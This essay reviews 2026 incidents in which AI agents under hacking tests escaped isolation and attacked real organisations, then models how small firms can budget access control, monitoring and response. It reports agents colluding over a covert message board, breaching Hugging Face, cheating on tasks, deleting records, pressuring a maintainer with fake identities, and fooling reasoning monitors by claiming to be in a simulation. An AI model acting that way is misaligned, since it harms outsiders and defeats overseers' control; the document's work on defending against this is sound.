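In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. All three had some good safety measures, but in each case a measure that could have prevented or shortened the incident was missing, switched off or used only for other work.

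Testers deliberately switch off some safeguards when measuring a model's hacking ability. The filters on a released model block many requests for help with hacking, so a test with the filters on would measure how well they work rather than what the model can do. With the filters off, the test depends more on isolation, monitoring and people who can stop it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

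In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. Some agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data, apparently looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. By its account, staff had several chances to see the danger coming:

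| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet | The finding did not reach the leaders who later needed it |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
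| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and monitoring raised another alert | Staff opened an incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
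| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity | Staff investigated, began stopping the runs, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts before the breach. The failures came after the alerts, in how people interpreted them, told one another about them and decided whether to stop.

The on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised service. They closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations restart two days later. Agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July.

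If those leaders had known that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for weeks, they would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluations off. Telling them would have taken almost no resources. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs, and that weak escalation contributed to the breach.

The right decision was harder to see in June than it is now. Agents in a hacking test are meant to attack systems, so staff may see an alert about suspicious activity as a sign that the test is working. To tell a normal run from an escape, they need to know exactly which systems the agents are allowed to access.

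### Monitors that covered other work

OpenAI also had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That estimate is probably generous. OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, and it is easier to catch something you have already seen. Staff might also have let the run continue after an earlier alert, as they did on 27 June.

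OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond to the most serious alerts. In June, responders needed a reason to stop a run. Now they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

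The September escape triggered an alert within 15 minutes, while the Hugging Face breach went undetected for eight days. This suggests that the extra monitoring helps, but it is only one case, and a different kind of escape might take longer to detect.

OpenAI also found that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity, but some would have been more useful than others during a test. Testers turn off the filters for dangerous cyber requests because those filters would flag the agents' work on ExploitGym itself. If left on, they would have flagged the whole test and couldn't have identified which runs had escaped.

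Two of the other guardrails look more promising. One is a second model that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. The other is the set of standing instructions and software that OpenAI's products use to restrict what agents do. These could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

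Written instructions cost little and need nobody on duty, so they seem worth having even without the other measures. But they are not enough for a large test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and if instructions had stopped 99% of them, seven would still have taken part. Lohn found the same difficulty with many attackers. The instructions might work better than this suggests, because the agents encouraged one another and a smaller group would have had fewer members to recruit others.

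### An outside review of one week

OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Their report describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. According to Redwood Research, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and, according to METR (2026), later supplied a fuller dataset to fill gaps they had pointed out.

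Three people could not read all of this by hand in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

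OpenAI also chose the period the review would cover, which was 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The investigators therefore examined the attack closely but spent little time on the six weeks of warnings before it. Those weeks contain the best evidence about how OpenAI's measures depended on one another, and almost all of it comes from OpenAI.

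### Anthropic's single layer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April 2026, according to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems but stopped once it recognised that they were real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude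 Opus 4.6.

The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, so none of these models had to break out of anything to reach it. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, which may have made them more likely to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had a reliable process for checking that the environment was sealed. The prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and for most evaluations Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished.

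Anthropic believes that these incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the environments as intended. This supports the first position, because one working access control would have prevented all four without any monitoring. But an organisation that relies on a single layer has to make sure that layer is in place, and a check before each run would have taken far less work than the investigation that followed.

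Keeping the transcripts also had some value, even though nobody had read them all, because without them Anthropic could not have found the incidents or told the victims. But they were much less useful than live monitoring would have been, since the January incident stayed hidden for about seven months.

Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more protection. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers who use models without the normal cyber safeguards must now commit to similar rules, which include checking the isolation before every evaluation and telling the model what is out of bounds.

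### More flags than people could review

Anthropic had trouble with monitoring in its training as well. Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", which contain the tasks and rewards. If a flaw in an environment lets a model earn the reward by cheating, training can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic used automated monitors to find these flaws, and people decided what to do about each one.

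By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Suppose the monitors flag 50 environments a week and the reviewers can check 30. After ten weeks, 200 environments are waiting for review. A better monitor would find more flaws and make the backlog longer. The company gains protection only if it hires reviewers, reduces false alarms, slows production or keeps every flagged environment out of use until someone has checked it.

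In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after repairs. It also began requiring new certification for every repaired environment.

Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI staff made a similar decision in June, when they investigated a real alert and saw no need to act. If only one flag in 20 is real, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 95% of the time and will learn very little about the mistake from experience. Anthropic is tightening its rules for dismissing a flag.

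Anthropic trained a model on 80 of the flawed environments to test their effect. In simulations, this model broke out of isolation and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that filtering environments prevents harm, but it used only environments with known flaws, so it can't show how much damage a few wrongly dismissed flags do in ordinary training.

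Anthropic wasn't short of resources. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, before the company discovered the incidents. They had reduced access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic by default and improved monitoring. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners.

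OpenAI had a similar gap: it had already built monitors but didn't apply them to ExploitGym. In both cases, managers protected the activities they considered risky and treated testing mainly as a source of safety.

### Which safeguards would have caught which incidents?

In September, Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had found first:

| Safeguard | Would it have caught them? |
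|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions during a test | Yes, reliably |
| Cyber classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5 | All three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions by autonomous coding agents | Two of three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Two of three, but not the Mythos 5 incident |

Testers can't leave the cyber classifiers on without blocking much of what they want to measure. The live monitors avoid this problem if they block only actions outside the test, so they are more useful for evaluations. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so they may do less well on new kinds of incidents.

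The last row shows that two measures can share a weakness. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The monitor accepted that reasoning and concluded that nobody was being harmed. METR's AI tools had the same problem with OpenAI's agents. A company that uses one AI system to check another's reasoning therefore also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as a block on outgoing connections.

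More testing before release might not have revealed the problem either. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has now added one.

### A test with the internet left on

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because human attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

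Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other, out of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had isolated the agents from its own internal systems. No agent tried to break through that barrier, so the incident doesn't show how strong it was. The barrier also didn't protect outsiders, who were exposed to risk from a test they didn't know about.

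AISI's incident response worked well once it started. General security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. Live monitoring of the test could have stopped the runs up to three days earlier, whereas a faster response to the alert could have saved less than an hour.

AISI did not set detailed limits on internet use in this evaluation, although it did in all its others. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An organisation can therefore end up with partial adoption without dropping any measures, if its AI systems become more capable and its measures stay the same.

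AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The same gap in protection was therefore much more dangerous with Mythos 5 than with the others. A tester who had used only the other three might have concluded that open access was safe.

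Tasks that agents couldn't solve as intended also seem to have played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Both AISI and Anthropic now want testers to confirm beforehand that a task is solvable. This check takes few resources, but it wouldn't prevent all misbehavior, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

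### Accounts from the organisations involved

Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures. They have the best records but also reputations to protect. An honest first account can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that its models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had withdrawn that strong claim about the models' beliefs and concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness had contributed.

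METR is due to provide a second opinion on Anthropic. The company agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, with access to transcripts beyond those of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information. This is a broader remit than OpenAI gave for its review.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs supported it but argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they will spend most of their time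 keeping up with its documents. His objection resembles Anthropic's own problem with flags, since more access produces more to read and the number of readers limits what they find.

The incidents are also a poor guide to how often a missing measure leads to harm, because organisations seldom publish reports about tests in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's first search gives some idea of the rate, since it found three incidents involving six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts, from training as well as tests, found no further cases as serious as the four. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

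These searches may have missed something, as Anthropic's first one did. Other companies may have had incidents that they did not find, or that they did not disclose, since reporting is still voluntary in the United States. METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

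### Did the tests do more harm than good?

The usual defence of these evaluations is that they revealed a danger before it became worse. Irregular, a company that worked with Anthropic on its review, made this argument in a statement quoted by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, saying the findings further demonstrated the need for rigorous testing.

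A poorly contained test can be worth running, but only if people act on the results. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a £10 million break-in and a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cost £10 million after release. The test adds £100,000 of expected harm and prevents £500,000, so it is worth running. But if nobody reads the results, or staff already know about the flaw and haven't acted, the test still adds £100,000 of expected harm and prevents none.

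OpenAI's July runs come close to that bad case. Staff had already seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, so the company could have learned much of what the breach revealed by investigating those earlier warnings. Poor isolation also made the evaluation less accurate as well as more dangerous, because most agents found the expected answer by cheating and OpenAI's scoring didn't check whether they had used the intended method.

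However, cancelling ExploitGym would not have removed the danger, because agents had first learned to get around these controls during training. The breach also forced people to act on a problem they had overlooked. OpenAI extended its monitoring, and Anthropic searched its own records. If the companies would otherwise have waited until a more capable model did something worse, the July runs may have prevented more harm than they caused. But Hugging Face bore some of that harm without having agreed to it.

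Anthropic's evaluations probably did more good than harm. Very few runs led to a break-in, and Anthropic uses the results of its cyber evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. The runs that went wrong are harder to defend. They harmed other organisations, and for months Anthropic learned nothing about the problem from them because nobody had noticed what the models had done.

AISI has the strongest case, because its staff noticed the behaviour within days, stopped it, published what they had learned and found no lasting harm. They might not have learned the same thing from a sealed test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

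That is a good reason to allow some tests on the live internet, but not to run them without live monitoring. A monitor that blocks a harmful action just before it happens would still show testers what the agent had tried to do. Without one, AISI depended on a stranger's decision to reject the agent's code.

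## Choosing and ordering measures under a fixed budget

OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid for the measures they lacked in those tests. A small company often can't afford every measure, and its best choice depends on how the measures work together.

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay suppliers and answer customers. With no safety measures, it expects to lose £100,000 a year to the agents' mistakes and to people who exploit them. It can buy four measures, with invented prices and effects:

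- access control (£4,000), which prevents half of the loss
- monitoring (£3,000) and incident response (£2,000), which do nothing apart but together prevent 60% of whatever loss remains
- evaluation (£3,000), which does nothing alone but shows the company where to tighten its access control, so that access control prevents 80% of the loss instead of 50%

All four cost £12,000 and leave an expected loss of £8,000, because 20% of the loss gets past access control and 40% of that gets past monitoring and response.

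### Ranking the measures one at a time

A manager with £5,000 who judges each measure separately will find that only access control reduces the expected loss, to £50,000. Monitoring and response together would also have fitted the budget, and would have reduced it to £40,000.

Four measures make only 16 combinations, counting the empty one, so the manager can check them all:

| Budget | Best set | Expected loss left |
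|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | Access control | £50,000 |
| £5,000 to £6,999 | Monitoring and response | £40,000 |
| £7,000 to £11,999 | Access control and evaluation | £20,000 |
| £12,000 | All four | £8,000 |

The best set for £5,000 has nothing in common with the best set for £7,000.

The manager could try to improve the ranking by repeating it after each purchase. Once the company has access control, evaluation is worth £30,000 a year, so the manager would then buy it. But monitoring and response are each worth nothing without the other. A manager with £12,000 would therefore stop after spending £7,000, with £20,000 of expected loss remaining.

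Treating monitoring and response as a single item solves that problem but creates another. Access control prevents £12,500 of loss for each £1,000 it costs, and the pair prevents £12,000 for each £1,000. If the manager buys whatever offers the best rate, as the developer does in Shlegeris's model, she still spends £5,000 on access control and has £1,000 left, which buys nothing useful.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, shows that choosing independent security measures under a budget is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose what to pack under a weight limit. For a short list, comparing every possible set of measures is reliable. A spreadsheet can handle ten measures, but each added measure doubles the number of sets, and twenty measures make more than a million.

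The effects will be guesses, so the manager should also check how large an error would change the decision. At £5,000, monitoring and response are the better choice only if they prevent more than half of the loss. A manager who thinks the true figure is between 40% and 70% has no strong reason to prefer either option. The choice at £7,000 is less sensitive to such errors, because access control and evaluation remain the best set as long as together they prevent more than 60% of the loss.

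### The budget the company expects later

If the company pays for its measures by the month, it can switch to the best set whenever its budget changes. But it can't get back the money it has spent on setting up software or training staff. Suppose all the costs are of this kind, and the company has £5,000 now and will have more next year. The table adds up the expected loss over the two years:

| Total budget by next year | Monitoring and response first | Access control first |
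|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £80,000 | £100,000 |
| £7,000 | £80,000 | £70,000 |
| £9,000 | £60,000 | £70,000 |
| £12,000 | £48,000 | £58,000 |

If the company expects only £2,000 more, it should start with access control and save the spare £1,000 so that it can add evaluation next year. If it started with monitoring and response instead, it would have nothing useful to spend the £2,000 on. If it expects no more money, or at least £4,000 more, it should start with monitoring and response.

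Starting with monitoring and response would cost £10,000 more than the alternative in one of these four cases and save £10,000 to £20,000 in the other three, so a manager can weigh the two options without knowing next year's budget.

### Tracing how an accident would happen

Engineers draw a fault tree to look for measures that depend on each other. They start with the accident and work backwards, asking what would have to fail for it to happen. In the example, a harmful payment goes through if access control doesn't block it *and* nobody stops it in time. Nobody stops it in time if monitoring misses it *or* nobody responds.

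A minimal cut set is a group of failures that is just enough to cause the accident. If any one of them didn't happen, the rest would not cause it. This tree has two:

- access control fails and monitoring fails
- access control fails and response fails

A company has no protection if it lacks every measure in at least one cut set. If it buys only monitoring, it still lacks both measures in the second cut set, access control and response, so its money is wasted. Access control works alone because it appears in both cut sets. Monitoring and response each appear in only one, so without access control the company needs both.

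Some cut sets contain a single failure, such as the illness of an engineer who runs every measure by herself.

Evaluation is not a separate barrier in the tree because it only lowers how often access control fails, from 50% of the time to 20%. A manager who listed only the barriers would overlook evaluation.

Engineers rank the parts of a system with importance measures. The Birnbaum measure is the chance of an accident if a part is certain to fail, minus the chance if it is certain to work. For a company with no safety measures, access control scores 1 and monitoring and response both score 0. If the company buys monitoring that catches 75% of harmful payments, the score for response rises to 0.75.

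In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä describe the same effect from their work at Finland's nuclear safety authority. Changing one component's reliability changes the importance measures, so an organisation needs to recalculate its ranking after each improvement. Recalculating doesn't help with the first purchase, though, because the original ranking gives no reason to buy monitoring.

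The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of accident risk that comes from cut sets containing a given part. With no safety measures in place, all three barriers are absent in every accident, so each scores 100%. These scores correctly show that monitoring matters, but not that buying it alone would achieve nothing.

Neither measure accounts for cost. In their slides *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017), Mancuso and colleagues warn that experts who choose by importance consider costs and practical limits only afterwards, and may end up with a worse set of safety measures than they could have had.

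In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) compared whole sets of measures instead. They turned the fault tree into a network of probabilities and used an algorithm to find the sets that left the least risk at each level of spending. When they tested this on the airlock of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, these sets left considerably less risk at different cost levels than those chosen by importance.

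That is one case study, and it compares calculated risks, not accidents. In some systems the two methods choose nearly the same measures. Nuclear engineers also have records of how often their components fail, which a company with AI agents usually lacks. But listing the cut sets requires no data and is enough to show that monitoring without response wastes money.

### Asking experts instead

A manager without failure rates might turn to expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts rated the measures one by one, saying how far they agreed that each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. These are some of the results, from the risk with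 the least agreement to the risk with the most:

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits. Some measures ranked differently in these sets than in the separate ratings, including a ban on high-stakes uses, which moved up, and access for outside researchers, which moved down. Uuk and colleagues suggest that some measures may be more useful in combination and others less useful, but warn that the shifts could reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

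Counting how often experts choose each measure can also hide which combinations they recommended. Suppose half of a panel recommends monitoring with response, and the other half recommends access control with evaluation. Each measure then has the support of half the panel. A manager who picks two of the four at random has a two-in-three chance of getting a pair that nobody recommended.

The ratings are a poor guide for a small company in other ways. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required every measure, companies carried each one out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. The survey did not account for costs. It concerned the developers of the largest models, and some measures, such as board risk committees, make little sense for a company with ten employees. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, and three quarters of the people invited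 did not complete the survey.

A larger and newer survey ranks risks rather than measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts estimated that, if organisations carried on as they were, 18 of the risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", they put only five risks above 10%.

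The experts expected safety measures to help, but they judged them as a package, so their answers don't show which ones to fund first. Saeri and colleagues leave a similar study of mitigations for later. Their ranking concerns harm to the whole world, so a company whose main worry is a payment agent will need its own list.

### How much is worth spending?

A manager who can ask for a bigger budget also needs to know when to stop. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They modelled a company that protects one set of information, such as a customer list, against one threat. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z on security reduces the chance of success from v to S(z,v), and the company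 wants to make its net benefit as large as possible:

Net benefit = (v − S(z,v))L − z

It should keep spending until the last pound prevents exactly one pound of expected loss.

In one of the two types of protection they studied, every pound removes the same share of the loss that remains. The table shows what this implies for an expected loss of £100,000, to the nearest £500:

| Share of the remaining loss that each £1,000 removes | Best amount to spend | Loss left |
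|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £0 | £100,000 |
| 2% | £35,000 | £49,500 |
| 2.7% | £37,000 | £36,500 |
| 5% | £32,000 | £19,500 |
| 10% | £22,500 | £9,500 |

The best amount to spend is highest for protection of intermediate strength, because very weak protection isn't worth buying and very strong protection works at little cost. That amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for their other type of protection.

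Lelarge later proved that the ceiling holds if each extra pound removes no more of the remaining loss, as a proportion, than the previous pound did. Independent measures meet this condition if the company buys the best-value measures first and can buy fractions of a measure.

The limit of 37% of expected loss can fail for measures that work only together. Suppose monitoring and response were the only measures available and cost £50,000 instead of £5,000. They would still prevent £60,000 of loss, so the company should buy them, even though they cost half of the expected loss. A manager who treated 37% as a firm limit would buy neither, or would buy monitoring alone, which would prevent no loss. The limit can also fail for a single measure that the company must buy whole.

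The ceiling can fail even when spending can vary smoothly. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers threats that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. In a limiting case of these examples, removing a £100,000 expected loss would cost £100,000, but the best plan is to spend about £50,000 and accept a remaining expected loss of £25,000. By relaxing one technical condition, Willemson also constructs cases in which the best amount to spend is close to the whole expected loss.

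The original model also leaves out harm to other people. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version that includes it. If an accident would cost the company £100,000 and outsiders £200,000, 37% of the total is about £110,000, which is more than the company's entire loss. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for catastrophic losses, so it can't be used to cap spending on protecting the weights of a dangerous AI model.

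A company with £5,000 to protect itself against a £100,000 loss will run out of money long before it reaches the model's spending ceiling, so the ceiling hardly matters. The more useful part of the model is the principle of comparing how much loss the next pound would prevent in each place it could be spent.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns this advice into four steps. A company estimates the value of each set of information, estimates the chance of a breach, arranges the results in a grid, and adds money to each set as long as the next $1 million prevents at least $1 million of loss. The most exposed set doesn't always need the most money. In the paper's invented example, a set worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach receives $4 million. A set of the same value with an 80% chance receives only $3 million, because the paper assumes that spending works faster where the weakness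 is greatest.

Adding money in small steps works if the returns keep diminishing. In the four-measure example, the first £3,000 spent on monitoring prevents nothing, so a manager using this method would stop before funding response.

The company in Gordon and Loeb's model also decides only once how much to spend. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the company adjust its spending as attacks arrive. In this model, each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, as when criminals learn of a new flaw. In one illustration, each attack directly leads to 0.6 more on average, which raises the long-run rate of attacks to two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

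In the model, a company that responds to these bursts does significantly better than one that fixes its spending in advance. But the model describes a large organisation facing many attacks, and a small company can't adjust its security from hour to hour. It could still keep some money in reserve to spend after the first attack.

### Alternatives to thin coverage

Spreading the budget across all four measures, as some managers will want to do, leaves a much larger expected loss than the £40,000 that remains when monitoring and response cover all the agents' work. Suppose the cost of each measure depends on how much of the work it covers, so that £5,000 pays for all four measures on five twelfths of the work. The expected loss then falls to £66,000 if each measure covers a different random selection of the work, or to £62,000 if all four cover the same work.

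The company could reduce its expected loss further on the same £5,000 budget by doing less of the dangerous work. Suppose the payment agent causes £70,000 of the £100,000 expected loss. If the company switches that agent off and uses monitoring and response for the rest, the expected loss falls to £12,000, compared with £40,000 with the agent running. This is worth doing if the agent's work is worth less than £28,000 a year.

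The lost work is the main drawback, but the employees who take over the payments will make mistakes too, and some may start using an AI tool that the company hasn't approved. Limiting the size of each payment may be a good compromise, since it keeps most of the agent's usefulness and prevents the largest losses.

The company could also share the cost of a measure with others. Suppose a provider monitors agents and responds to alerts for fifty companies, charging each £3,000. Doing both alone would cost the company £5,000, so the service reduces the cost of the full set from £12,000 to £10,000. It also makes the order of purchase easier to choose. The company can buy the service first, which leaves £40,000 of expected loss. When its total budget reaches £7,000, it can add access control, which leaves £20,000. At £10,000 it can add evaluation, which leaves £8,000. At each stage, no other set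 it could afford would leave a lower expected loss, so it never has reason to regret an earlier purchase.

A company that uses a shared provider depends on people who don't know its business. The provider's staff need authority to stop the company's agents without first waking a director, and an attacker who breaks into the provider may be able to use its access. If one flaw affects all fifty companies on the same night, the provider may have too few people to respond to everyone.

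A third option is to protect only the riskiest activity, but protect it fully. If the company can buy the full set of measures for the payment agent alone for £5,000, it can reduce that agent's expected loss from £70,000 to £5,600. The other £30,000 of expected loss remains, so the total is £35,600, slightly less than with monitoring and response for everything. This option is worse if the agent causes less than about 65% of the original loss. If it causes only half, the remaining expected loss is £54,000.

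This option therefore depends on knowing where the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on work they considered risky and overlooked their evaluations. Staff may also move work from the protected agent to an unprotected one because the unprotected agent has fewer restrictions.

### A procedure for a small organisation

A small organisation could put these methods together in the following order:

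1. List what each AI system can do, and roughly estimate the harm it could cause, including harm to other people. This step rests on reasoning. The estimates only need to be good enough to separate an agent that makes payments from one that drafts emails.

2. Set the cheap limits that work without anyone's help, such as read-only permissions, payment limits and blocks on outgoing connections. There is some direct evidence for this step, because Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its four incidents.

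3. For each serious accident that could still happen, write down the cut sets and look for any in which the organisation has none of the measures. This is standard engineering practice, but its use for AI agents rests on reasoning.

4. Combine measures that do nothing apart into single items. Compare every affordable set, first for this year's budget and then for the budget expected next year. The arithmetic is sound if the estimates are, and the nuclear case study gives it some support. An organisation that can't make even rough estimates could start from a ready-made core and add limits for its own agents.

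5. Check whether switching off an activity, sharing a service or protecting only the riskiest activity would leave less harm for the same money. This step rests on reasoning, and the answer depends heavily on local prices.

6. Carry out the chosen measures every time before adding more. The evidence here comes from outside AI, in the American hospital surveys and the Ugandan literacy trial, and neither shows for certain that reliability or follow-up made the difference.

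7. Test the measures. Confirm that test environments are sealed before each run, send harmless alerts, and time how long people take to stop an agent. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for checking isolation and practising the response. An organisation with enough alerts could run them as a small factorial trial.

8. Keep some money in reserve, and repeat the procedure after an incident, a change of budget or the arrival of a more capable model. The case for a reserve comes from mathematical models of attackers. The case for repeating the procedure has more direct support, since AISI left its agents' internet access open after the models had become capable enough to misuse it.
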